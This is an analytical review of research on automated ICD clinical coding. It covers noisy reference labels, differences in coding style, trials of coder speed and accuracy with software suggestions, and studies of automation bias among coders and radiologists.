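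The reference codes in MIMIC-III, the dataset PLM-ICD was trained on, have similar problems. Most of its discharge summaries include a list of diagnoses. Searle and colleagues ran a program over these lists and compared the results with the codes the hospital had assigned. The program often found a condition that had no matching code. A doctoral student and a qualified coder checked a sample of these cases and judged 88% of the program's codes correct. Searle and colleagues concluded that the hospital had under-coded some of the most frequent conditions by up to 35%.

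To estimate how many reference codes have no support in the discharge summary, Ghaffari and colleagues had GPT-5 sort 1,028 mismatches between its own codes and the reference codes for 25 MIMIC-III stays, including procedure codes. Of the 551 reference codes the system had missed, GPT-5 classified 243 (44%) as unsupported by the discharge summary. No coder checked this sorting, and the support may have been elsewhere in the patient's record. If the sorting is even roughly right, much of the low recall has little to do with the model's ability to read a summary.

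In the largest study of the problem, Edin and colleagues trained a classifier similar to PLM-ICD on records from 1.8 million hospital patients in eastern Denmark, from 2006 to 2016, and tested it on another 270,000. The records included notes, drugs and laboratory results, but the researchers left out adult psychiatry and very long records. Micro-F1 was 71.8% for disease categories, which correspond roughly to the first three characters of a code. For full codes, a version trained on one million patients reached 54.6%.

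The model agreed with hospital staff much less often on codes that usually appear as secondary diagnoses. For three groups of these codes, Edin and colleagues lowered the model's threshold for flagging a case, to 0.05 for suicidal behavior and 0.1 for the other two. The model then found more of the cases that staff had coded, but it also flagged thousands that staff had not coded. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 of these uncoded cases for each condition.

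| | Suicidal behavior and self-harm | Overweight and obesity | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that staff coded | 389 | 4,870 | 23,510 |
| Share the model found, standard threshold | 21.3% | 52.8% | 61.3% |
| Share the model found, lower threshold | 64.5% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| Uncoded cases the model flagged | 917 | 6,551 | 25,529 |
| Supported by the record, sample of 50 | 86% | 76% | 74% |

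If the samples are representative, staff left out about 18,900 cases of high blood pressure, nearly as many as they coded. They left out about as many cases of overweight and obesity as they coded, and about twice as many cases of suicidal behavior and self-harm as they coded. With only 50 records sampled per condition, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, but the omissions would still be very large.

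The percentages depend on what counts as support. For high blood pressure, the 74% counts only records that mention the condition explicitly. In another 10%, the patient was taking blood-pressure drugs but nobody had written down the diagnosis. The study's abstract gives a range of 76–86% for the three conditions, which fits only if those drug-only cases count as correct. The introduction gives 66–72%, which matches none of the three results. For suicidal behavior, the 86% includes cases that the researchers inferred from events such as a large overdose of paracetamol, and a coder might not be allowed to make that inference.

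An explicit mention does not by itself justify a secondary diagnosis. The condition must also have mattered during the stay, so some of the uncoded cases may have been legitimate omissions. The researchers checked the cases themselves, using a tool that highlighted the words behind the model's score, and two of them work for Corti, which sells coding software. These problems are unlikely to account for thousands of cases, but professional coders who did not know which codes the model had proposed might well have found lower percentages.

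### How a model learns to leave codes out

The model gave cases of suicidal behavior low confidence scores, even though the highlighted words showed that it was relying on the right evidence, including explicit mentions of suicide attempts. This puzzled Edin and colleagues at first, but they concluded that the model had learned to score these cases low from the omissions in its training data.

The arithmetic of training explains how this happens. For each code, training penalizes the model by −log p if staff assigned the code and by −log(1 − p) if they did not, where p is the confidence score. Suppose that 100 training records mention high blood pressure equally clearly, but staff coded it in only 30. If the model gives all 100 the same score, the total penalty is

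L(p) = −30 log p − 70 log(1 − p)

If staff coded the condition for 30 of the 100 patients, the training loss is smallest when the software's score p satisfies 30/p = 70/(1 − p), so p = 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would not propose the code for any of the patients, although it had recognized the condition in every note. The score estimates how often staff code the condition when they see such a note, so the software will always leave out a code that staff usually leave out.

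Choosing the threshold with the best F1 score does not help, because every correct code that staff omitted counts as a false alarm. Edin and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each code, but that would require reliable reference codes for thousands of conditions, which nobody has. Showing the coder the ten highest-scoring codes avoids part of the problem, since a code with a score of 0.30 may still be among them. In the Danish data, the model's top ten included 90% of the secondary diagnoses that staff had coded, but nobody knows the figure for those they had not coded.

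Models can also learn to suggest codes that the notes don't support. Staff had coded heart failure in 7,454 of the test cases, and the model gave the code a score below 0.2 in 1,312 of these. Edin and colleagues checked 50 of the low-scoring cases and found no clear evidence of heart failure in 62%. Where staff regularly assigned a code without documenting the condition, the model learned to predict it from administrative details in the note, without any medical evidence. A hospital that used such a model would get wrong suggestions that matched its past practice, and its coders might find them familiar.

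### Coding style

Careful coders also produce different lists from identical notes. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, compared two teams that had each coded the same 110 outpatient notes. Their lists had an average Jaccard score of 73%. If one team's codes were the reference, the other team's F1 score could be at most about 84%.

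Mistakes explained only part of the disagreement between the two teams. Two clinical coders reviewed every code and marked it as defensible or not. They accepted 202 of one team's 225 codes and 197 of the other's 228. Removing the indefensible codes raised agreement only to 77%. For one patient, the two teams' lists had no code in common, but the reviewers accepted every code on both. The lists had different codes for the patient's constipation, and only one included the patient's quadriplegia.

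Shing and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to *coding style*, a team's or hospital's consistent policy on what to code and how much documentation to require. They describe coding as a probability:

p(code | note, style)

The probability that a coder assigns a certain code depends on the note and the coder's style. The coder chooses among the codes that the guidelines allow, and style determines which of those are likely. A normal test gives the software the note but not the coder's style, so part of the software's score depends on how well it happens to match the habits of whoever wrote the reference list.

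The researchers measured style on ten scales from 1 to 5, six of them for diagnosis codes. One scale runs from coding only the main complaint (1) to coding every problem in the record (5). Others cover how readily a coder infers a diagnosis from drugs or test results, and how specific the codes are. A language model rated a sample of coded notes from each data source, and the researchers averaged its ratings into a profile. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to code new notes, each preceded by a written description of that profile. As a control, they tried profiles with every scale at 1 or at 5. The table shows F1 scores for diagnosis codes.

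| Data | No style | Matching style | All scales at 1 | All scales at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient conversations, summarized | 44.5% | 59.1% | 35.2% | 31.0% |
| Outpatient notes from several hospitals | 28.8% | 55.2% | 51.1% | 14.4% |
| Shared outpatient notes, first team's codes | 47.7% | 69.6% | 50.7% | 27.5% |
| Shared outpatient notes, second team's codes | 45.8% | 65.9% | 54.4% | 25.3% |
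| MIMIC-IV inpatient summaries | 48.8% | 46.1% | 10.7% | 38.4% |

The largest gain, 26 points, was on the notes from several hospitals. The model had no further training, so it must already have been able to find many of the codes it seemed to get wrong. But with every scale at 1, the score on these notes was already 22 points higher, so the model's main fault had been coding more than these hospitals do. The reference codes for this dataset came from mixed sources and may include some suggested by software.

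For inpatients, the matching style lowered the score by almost three points. The model was following the instructions, because the extreme profiles changed its score a lot. Shing and colleagues suspect that the problem is the scales, which they designed for outpatient visits with an average of 2.3 codes, whereas the MIMIC-IV stays averaged 14.5. Most inpatient ratings were near the top of the scale, which left little room to distinguish one hospital's long code lists from another's. Hospitals may well have inpatient coding styles, but this experiment does not show that describing them to the software improves its codes.

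It also leaves the disagreement between the two teams largely unexplained. The teams chose different codes, although their average profiles were nearly identical. Some of the difference may be chance, because a coder who has two acceptable codes to choose from might choose differently next week. Testing this would require the same coders to code the same notes twice. Some may also be error that the reviewers missed, because they judged only the codes on the lists and so could not mark a team's omission of a reportable condition as indefensible. The 77% is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the disagreement is harmless.

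### When a disagreement is an overlooked error

It helps to separate the codes that the rules *require* for a stay from the codes that the record *supports*. Call the required codes R and the supported codes S. A coder's final list L is defensible if it includes everything in R and nothing outside S:

R ⊆ L ⊆ S

When the record supports two competing codes for the same condition, as with the constipation, the list needs one of them. Many lists can pass this test, and they may lead to different payments.

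A coder overlooks a wrong suggestion by keeping a proposed code outside S. A coder overlooks a missing suggestion by not adding a code in R that the software did not propose. Leaving out a code that is in S but not in R is a matter of style. For the woman with pneumonia, accepting I25.2 is an error under any style, because the heart attack was a week old and nothing in the record supports an earlier one. Leaving out I21.4 is also an error, because the ward team treated her for the heart attack.

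Other cases are less clear. Suppose a patient takes the same blood-pressure tablets in hospital as at home, and the notes mention high blood pressure once. One coder might count the tablets as treatment during the stay and report the condition, while another might not. Coders can settle some of these questions with guidelines and others with local policy.

A researcher who compares coders' final lists with a single reference list will therefore count some differences in style as errors, and will miss any error that both lists share, such as an omitted diagnosis. To count overlooked errors properly, someone has to check each disputed code against the record and search the record for required codes missing from both lists, which is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to plant errors that are wrong under any style in the software's suggestions and count how many the coders catch.

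## What trials show about speed and accuracy when coders use suggestions

Researchers who test coding software with coders have so far measured how long the coders take and how well their final codes match a reference list, with and without suggestions. They have not measured how many errors coders catch, which is harder, and even these simpler trials are scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, includes only eleven on administrative and documentation work. Three of those measured efficiency objectively, and four measured the quality of the output.

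### How much time coders save

Chomutare and colleagues ran a randomized trial of Easy-ICD, their Scandinavian tool, between November 2023 and May 2024. They invited more than 100 coders in Norway and Sweden and got complete data from 15, most of whom had over five years' experience. Each coder coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries on a website, first ten long ones (307 words on average) and then ten short ones (166 words). Nine coders did the long summaries by hand and the short ones with the tool, and the other six did the reverse.

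On the long notes, the median time was 270 seconds by hand and 121.5 seconds with the tool. Using a statistical test, the researchers estimated the typical difference at 123 seconds, or 46% of the manual time, with a 95% confidence interval from 81 to 164 seconds. On the short notes, coders using the tool were slightly slower, at 119 seconds against 101.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

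The size of the saving on long notes is less certain than the interval suggests. The test treated the 150 results as independent, but they came from only 15 coders, and a slow coder is likely to be slow on all ten notes. The two groups also differed in how easily they could read the notes. Five of the six coders who used the tool on the long notes were Swedish, while six of the nine who worked by hand were Norwegian. The mostly Swedish group was faster on both sets of notes, including the set it coded without the tool.

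A rough calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the mostly Norwegian group takes g seconds longer per note than the other group, and the tool saves t seconds on any note. The medians then give

g + t = 270 − 121.5 = 148.5 (long notes)

g − t = 119 − 101.5 = 17.5 (short notes)

so g is 83 and t is about 66. On these assumptions the tool saves about half as much as the headline figure, and the difference between the groups is larger than the effect of the tool. If the tool saves nothing on short notes, the same arithmetic gives a saving of 131 seconds on long ones. Chomutare and colleagues favor something close to this second reading, and it is plausible that help is worth more on a longer text. But slower readers probably also lose more time on a longer text, which would bring the saving down again.

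Easy-ICD's task was also fairly easy. It covers a single ICD chapter, diseases of the digestive system, and chooses among 415 codes. All the notes came from a gastrointestinal department.

An older Taiwanese experiment found no time saving. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) had eight coders at a hospital in New Taipei City code one set of cases by hand and then another with a model's suggestions. The median time was 5 minutes 39 seconds by hand and 5 minutes 43 seconds with suggestions. Five coders got faster and three got slower. The coders said a case normally takes them 20 to 40 minutes, so the test cases may have been too simple for the tool to save much time. The article's conclusion nevertheless mentions a reduction from 20–40 minutes to 30 seconds per case, but the 30 seconds is only the time the software needs to produce its list of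 codes and doesn't include the coder's review.

Two small experiments in China found savings of about a third:

- Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, tested a system called CliniCoCo with nine coders and ten records. Each coder worked in one of three modes: by hand, with a bare list of suggestions, or with a fuller version that also highlighted text, retrieved similar cases and had an adjustable threshold. Both versions brought the time down to 10–12 minutes per record, 30 to 40% less than by hand. The fuller version was slightly slower than the bare list.
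- You, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MKE-Coder*, had four coders work on 100 records in three rounds: with their own system, with an older classifier, and alone. They left three weeks between rounds so that the coders would forget the records. With MKE-Coder, coding speed rose by 34% for the two novices and by 37% for the two coders with two to five years' experience.

MKE-Coder saves time partly because coders read less. The system shows evidence for each code, and You et al. intend coders to skip the rest of the record when that evidence fully supports the code. A coder who does this cannot find a diagnosis that the software left out.

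### A trial in a working hospital

The largest trial took place during normal work at a medical center in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten certified coders for 13 weeks in late 2024. The coders processed 10,688 discharge summaries, either by hand or with one of three models. They knew when they had suggestions but not which model produced them. An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, did not want to use the AI interface and withdrew.

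Coders were faster with all three models than by hand, and the differences were far too large to be chance variation between cases. But the time saved did not rise with the accuracy of the suggestions. The scores below are for the models on the trial's own records. HAN is a classifier, and the other two are language models with extra training on medical text.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rank by time saved |
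|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 70% | 42% | 53% | 1 |
| BioMistral | 78% | 73% | 75% | 2 |
| HAN | 34% | 17% | 22% | 3 |

HAN suggested only about one in six of the correct codes, and two thirds of its suggestions were wrong, yet coders who had it still finished sooner than coders who had no suggestions. Such a list seems unlikely to save much work. The coders noticed the difference in quality and gave BioMistral the highest satisfaction ratings and HAN the lowest.

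One possible explanation is timing. Dai and colleagues assigned the models in a random weekly rotation, but the share of summaries that coders processed with AI help rose from 37% in October to 80% in November and 91% in December. A random rotation would not normally produce such a steady rise, so coders or their managers presumably had some control over when to use the tool. The manual cases would then come disproportionately from October, and anything else that made coders faster over the autumn would look like an effect of the software. Coders may also have kept the harder cases for manual work. The software may still have saved time, but the HAN result is a reason to take both possibilities seriously.

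The abstract states that accuracy was maintained, but the results give accuracy figures only for the models, not for the coders' final lists. The trial's two research questions were about time and satisfaction, so it is weak evidence on whether the coders' work stayed as good.

The models' scores may be too high, because the reference codes appear to be the ones that coders chose during the trial, often with suggestions on the screen. If so, any wrong suggestion that a coder accepted was counted as correct.

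### Whether the final codes improve

In the Easy-ICD trial, coders got 62% of the long notes right by hand and 67% with the tool. On the short notes, they got 60% right by hand and 70% with the tool. Neither difference is statistically significant. The confidence intervals run from 11 points worse with the tool to 20 points better on the long notes, and from 5 points worse to 26 points better on the short notes. A trial of this size could therefore have missed a useful improvement or, on the long notes, a noticeable decline. A single senior Swedish coder set the reference codes, with advice from a Norwegian colleague on difficult cases.

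The researchers' protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding* (2024), lists the F1 score among the main outcomes, but the published article gives only the share of notes coded correctly. That share does not distinguish adding a wrong code from leaving out a right one.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that coders' median F1 score rose from 83.2% by hand to 92.2% with suggestions. The model's own F1 score was 71.5%, measured on records from a different hospital, where the researchers had trained it. If it did about as well on the test cases, the coders improved by using suggestions much less accurate than their own work. That is possible if they picked up codes they would have missed and rejected most of the wrong ones.

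Easier cases or practice could explain some of the gain, because the coders worked on different cases in the two parts and always had the tool in the second. The researchers report P < 0.05 from a test that ranks the eight coders' changes by size, but an exact calculation from the coders' published averages gives P = 0.055, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The averages for individual coders are more informative than the median. Six of the eight improved, and the weakest went from 65.2% to 89.2%. The strongest fell from 98.0% to 95.1%, and another fell from 84.8% to 82.7%. Perhaps the suggestions misled these two, but each coder had only five cases in the second part, so a single difficult record could also have lowered a coder's average.

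The gains in the Chinese experiments were also larger for less experienced coders. In You and colleagues' test, MKE-Coder raised accuracy by 8.65% for the novices and by 3.35% for the more experienced pair, compared with working alone. The older classifier raised it by only about 2% for the novices and hardly at all for the others. MKE-Coder was more accurate than the classifier, at 74% against 69%, and it also showed evidence, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these led to the larger gains. The test had only two coders at each level, and two colleagues with over five years' experience set the reference codes.

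MKE-Coder also starts from the doctor's list of diagnoses and looks for the best code for each one. This suits Chinese records, which include such a list, but a diagnosis the doctor forgot to list gets no suggestion.

The most striking figures come from Gao and colleagues, whose senior coders reached 95% precision and 95% recall with the full version of CliniCoCo. Their F1 score was above 93%, compared with 72% for seniors working by hand. But the trial split nine coders across three levels of experience and three modes, which leaves about one person per combination. The comparison between seniors may be little more than a comparison between two people, on ten records from a dataset limited to 100 codes.

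Interns' precision and recall were about 25 points higher with the full version than by hand, but they still did worse than CliniCoCo alone. At a suitable threshold, the software would have found more of the right codes for the same rate of false ones. The interns' changes to the list therefore made it worse on balance, which Gao and colleagues attribute to limited coding knowledge. Juniors and seniors did better than both the software alone and coders working by hand.

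The same experiment is the closest any of these researchers came to planting errors. They replaced some entries in the doctors' lists of diagnoses with vaguer or wrong ones and deleted others. Coders with CliniCoCo corrected many more of these errors than coders working by hand, including about three times as many of the deletions. So software can help a coder notice diagnoses that a doctor left out. The experiment did not test whether coders notice the software's own omissions, because the planted errors were in the record.

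### Errors that a comparison cannot find

The Kaohsiung hospital had introduced its first model, a version of HAN, in February 2023. In *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025) compared the model's codes with the coders' final codes for 2,632 stays from the first three months. These were only a sixth of all discharges, because the researchers excluded stays that involved procedures, had incomplete records or fell outside Taiwan's DRG system.

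The model's whole list was right in 10.6% of stays in February, 18.3% in March and 19.8% in April. When the model and the coder disagreed on the principal diagnosis, a coding professional checked the record to see whether the model's choice was also acceptable. The model failed to propose an acceptable principal diagnosis in 28% of stays in February, 34% in March and 39% in April. Over the study period, the researchers found 50 errors by the human coders, or 1.9% of stays.

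That figure is best read as a minimum, because coders could see the model's suggestions when they chose their codes. If a coder accepted a wrong principal diagnosis, the two lists matched and nobody opened the record again. The comparison could therefore reveal coders' errors only where they had departed from the model's suggestions.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the system reduces coders' work time, but they report no time measurements. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision*, analyzed the same stays and left the effect on coding time to future research.

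The table compares the six studies.

| Study | Coders and records | Time with suggestions | Quality of final codes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Taiwan, 2021 | 8 coders, 60 cases in all | No change | Median F1 up from 83.2% to 92.2% | Different cases, tool always second |
| Gao and colleagues, China, 2024 | 9 coders, 10 records | 30–40% less | Higher at all levels of experience | About one coder per combination |
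| Chomutare and colleagues, Norway and Sweden, 2025 | 15 coders, 20 notes each | 46% less on long notes, no clear change on short ones | No significant change | Groups differed in language, one ICD chapter |
| You and colleagues, China, 2025 | 4 coders, 100 records | Speed up 34–37% | Accuracy up 3–9% | Two coders per level |
| Lu and colleagues, Taiwan, 2025 | 2,632 hospital stays | Not measured | 50 coder errors found | Agreed codes not checked again |
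| Dai and colleagues, Taiwan, 2026 | 10 coders, 10,688 hospital stays | Less with all three models | Reported as maintained | Use of the tool rose during the trial |

The studies indicate that suggestions probably save time on long or complicated records. Suggestions also seem to raise average accuracy, at least for inexperienced coders, though the evidence on accuracy comes from very few people.

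These results may not apply at other hospitals. When Dai and colleagues ran BioMistral on records from a second Taiwanese hospital without retraining it, the F1 score fell from 75% to 62%. *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management* (2026), a review, describes limited transfer between hospitals as a general problem, since the models depend on local coding rules and on the quality of their training data. A hospital that buys a tool because of a trial elsewhere may therefore give its coders a less accurate list of suggested codes than the trial's coders had.

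### How the average can rise while errors get through

An average combines codes the software got right with codes it got wrong, and suggestions can affect the two in opposite ways. Suppose a group of hospital stays requires 1,000 codes. The software suggests 800 of them, misses the other 200, and also makes 200 wrong suggestions. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Codes on the coders' final lists | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
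|---|---|---|
| Required codes that the software proposes (800) | 640 | 760 |
| Required codes that the software leaves out (200) | 160 | 120 |
| The software's wrong suggestions (200) | 10 | 40 |
| Other wrong codes | 90 | 40 |

With suggestions, recall rises from 80% to 88%, precision from 89% to 92%, and F1 from 84% to 90%. A trial would show improvement on all three measures, and the coders' lists are better overall. But the coders now miss 80 of the codes that the software left out, up from 40 without suggestions. They also report 40 of the software's wrong codes, of which they would have reported only 10 on their own.

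The recall figure can be written as

recall = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of required codes that the software proposes, a is the share of those that the coder keeps, and b is the share of the remaining codes that the coder finds without help. In the example this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88. If coders search less carefully once a list is on the screen, which is one form of automation bias, b goes down. The better the software, the less this affects the average. With r at 0.95 and a unchanged, coders who never found a single missing code would still have a recall of 90%, ten points more than they managed without the software.

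Wrong suggestions can get through in a similar way, especially when part of the record seems to confirm them. Dai and colleagues describe a patient whose discharge diagnosis included "heart failure". The software proposed the unspecified code, but the admission history mentioned *chronic systolic* heart failure, which needs a more specific one. A coder who checked the suggestion only against the discharge diagnosis would have seen "heart failure" and accepted it. One slightly wrong code in a long list of mostly correct ones would barely change the average.

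A trial can show such effects only if it reports separately how often coders keep wrong suggestions and how often they add codes the software left out. None of the six studies does this. Chomutare and colleagues came close, because their website logged every suggestion and whether the coder accepted, changed or ignored it, but their article does not report how many accepted suggestions were wrong.

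## Why a coder who reviews suggestions can miss errors

A coder who reviews the software's list can let errors reach the bill by accepting a wrong suggestion or failing to add a missing code. Both mistakes can result from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or lack of output, over one's own check of the facts. The idea comes from aviation research, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the usual terms, "commission error" for following a wrong recommendation and "omission error" for failing to act because the machine gave no signal.

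A coder working by hand also overlooks diagnoses, so not every missed error is due to automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a strict measure of automation bias that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. Researchers count the cases in which a person gives the right answer, then changes it to match the machine's wrong one. This measure does not fit the usual form of assisted coding, in which the coder starts from a filled-in list and so gives no answer before seeing the machine's.

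### Why a missing code is harder to catch

A wrong suggestion gives the coder something specific to check, such as the date of a heart attack, but nothing on the screen points to a missing code. To find one, the coder has to search every patient's record without knowing which diagnosis to look for, and may still have missed others after finding it.

*CAC's a Tool, Not a Panacea* (Remer, 2017), an opinion piece about computer-assisted coding, describes an error that a coder missed. A patient under observation for broken ribs was then admitted because of abnormal liver tests. The cause was a bile duct stone, but this appeared only in a radiology report and, by implication, in a progress note. The software proposed the rib fractures as the principal diagnosis, and the coder agreed. To catch the error, the coder would have had to work out why the patient was admitted.

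The best measurements of the difference between working with and without AI suggestions come from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced NHS readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, their specificity (the share they correctly judged healthy) surprisingly rose from 21% to 39%.

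AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case in which the AI marked three areas. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it. The AI had given the areas low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

Readers may instead have become less willing to call anything suspicious by the AI round, which always came second. That would also have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that they searched less with AI. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. That difference is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity.

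### An experiment with text much like a coder's

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment closest to coding, reported in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They recruited 18 people with clinical training, whom they call clinicians, although 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students. The participants read sections of MIMIC-III notes, highlighted every mention of a symptom, disease, drug, test or procedure, and labeled each one from a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Each participant worked for about eight hours in total.

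In the first stage, participants chose for themselves which words to highlight. Five participants then searched for the label without help. Six saw ten recommended labels, which included a correct one 83% of the time. Seven saw the same recommendations, except that the researchers had removed the correct label from a quarter of the less obvious examples. The table gives the share of mentions that participants both found and labeled correctly. The first two rows are medians and the last is an average.

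| Mentions | No recommendations | Recommendations | Some right labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 80% | 76% |
| The model had no right label to offer | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| The researchers had removed the right label for the third group | 76% | 76% | 53% |

Recommendations halved the median time to label a mention, from six seconds to three, without making the labels worse overall. Participants could usually tell when the model had failed. They searched further 82% to 85% of the time when none of the recommended labels was right, compared with 17% when the right label was on the screen.

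The last row shows where that sense misled them. The right label was missing from the recommendations on these examples, but the model would normally have included it, and participants seem to have expected it to. They searched less often, 73% of the time, and settled for a related label or decided that none existed. For "echo", some accepted "ultrasonography" instead of looking for "echocardiogram". They did much worse than people who had no recommendations.

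In the second stage, most participants got notes in which the software had already highlighted mentions and labeled each one. They could accept, change or delete these suggestions and add their own. The suggestions covered 76% of the mentions, and 85% of the suggested labels were right. One group also got extra suggestions on words that nobody should have highlighted. The published group sizes add up to 17 people, three of whom worked without suggestions.

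| | Without filled-in suggestions | With filled-in suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions with a correct suggestion, found or accepted | 89% | Over 99% |
| Mentions with no suggestion, found by the participant | 74% | 58% |
| Compound terms with no suggestion, found by the participant | 64% | 31% |
| Wrong labels accepted unchanged | – | 17% |
| Improper mentions kept | – | 33% |

The participants caught most of the wrong labels. The ones they accepted often resembled the right label by name. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, and ten people accepted it. Participants were less careful about improper mentions, such as the word "sister", which is not a clinical concept. The group that saw these kept a third of them on average. (The paper gives their number as 21 in one place and 32 in another.)

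The larger problem was that participants missed mentions they should have added. Levy and colleagues compared each person's second-stage results with their own first-stage results on similar mentions. Participants without suggestions found 4% more in the second stage, while those with suggestions found 12% fewer, and only one person with suggestions improved. Those with suggestions did not notice the change, and all of them thought the suggestions had made the remaining mentions easier to find. One who said they had "made sure to double check" went from finding 63% of the mentions to finding 37%.

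Even so, the suggestions slightly raised the overall score. The recall formula from the coder trials gives a rough idea of why:

without suggestions: 0.76 × 0.89 + 0.24 × 0.74 ≈ 0.85

with suggestions: 0.76 × 0.99 + 0.24 × 0.58 ≈ 0.89

The 10 points gained on the suggested mentions outweigh the 16 points lost on the others, because the software covered three quarters of the text.

The experiment's task resembles coding, since a coder also finds conditions in a record and matches them to a very large vocabulary. But the participants did not choose a principal diagnosis, decide which conditions mattered during the stay or apply payment rules, and their mistakes had no consequences. Professional coders have more practice and more at stake, which suggests they would do better. However, their work can also be harder, because they may have to find a diagnosis in a separate document or put it together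 from several notes, while the mentions that participants overlooked were on the page as unmarked text.

### How often experts follow wrong suggestions

Radiologists have taken part in more such experiments than coders. They judge images, which is a different task, but they too are trained specialists who review a machine's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

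| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out, so these figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by 20 points. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than in a working system, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

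Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, on some of which the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these falsely marked scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged them normal in 19 of 30 readings both times. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that not everyone defers to the AI when it is wrong.

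*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that wrong AI estimates did not significantly lower the accuracy of trainees' BI-RADS ratings. But the trainees made worse management decisions. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Similarly, a coder could read a note correctly and still keep a suggested code that does not match it.

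People can still do better with AI than without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut reading work by 44%. This is consistent with the experiments on wrong suggestions, because average performance can improve even when some errors get through.

Figures from ordinary practice are rarer. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used a language model. Reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of the 115 appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians kept out about 42%. Some clinicians may have reached the same wrong conclusion without the model, so it may not have caused all 67. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure.

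### Trust and the effort of checking

A run of correct suggestions gives a coder good reason to check less. If checking a suggestion against the record takes 30 seconds, a coder finds an error every two and a half minutes on average when one suggestion in five is wrong, but only every 25 minutes when one in fifty is wrong. A coder who stops checking saves a lot of time and probably won't hear about a missed error unless an auditor finds it.

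Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a working hospital system through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. When the AI flagged nothing, they agreed 97% of the time. These rates measure agreement, so they do not show how often the radiologists were wrong. The radiologists may have learned, correctly, that the AI was better than they had thought, or they may have stopped looking closely. A hospital that records only acceptance rates cannot tell which has happened.

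Correcting an error also takes more effort than accepting it. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, participants needed one click to accept a suggestion, but replacing a wrong label took them about five seconds longer than labeling the mention from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested the effect of effort in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) by asking 2,784 members of the public to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference.

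The task was much simpler than coding, but a coder has a similar choice, since keeping a wrong code takes one click and replacing it takes several steps.

People differ greatly in how much they trust a machine. Most of Levy and colleagues' participants accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%. Skill did not explain the difference, since the participant who accepted 8% had performed below average in the first stage and the one who accepted 58% had performed above average. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably, and attitude predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors. A manager therefore can't assume that the best manual coder will also be the best reviewer.

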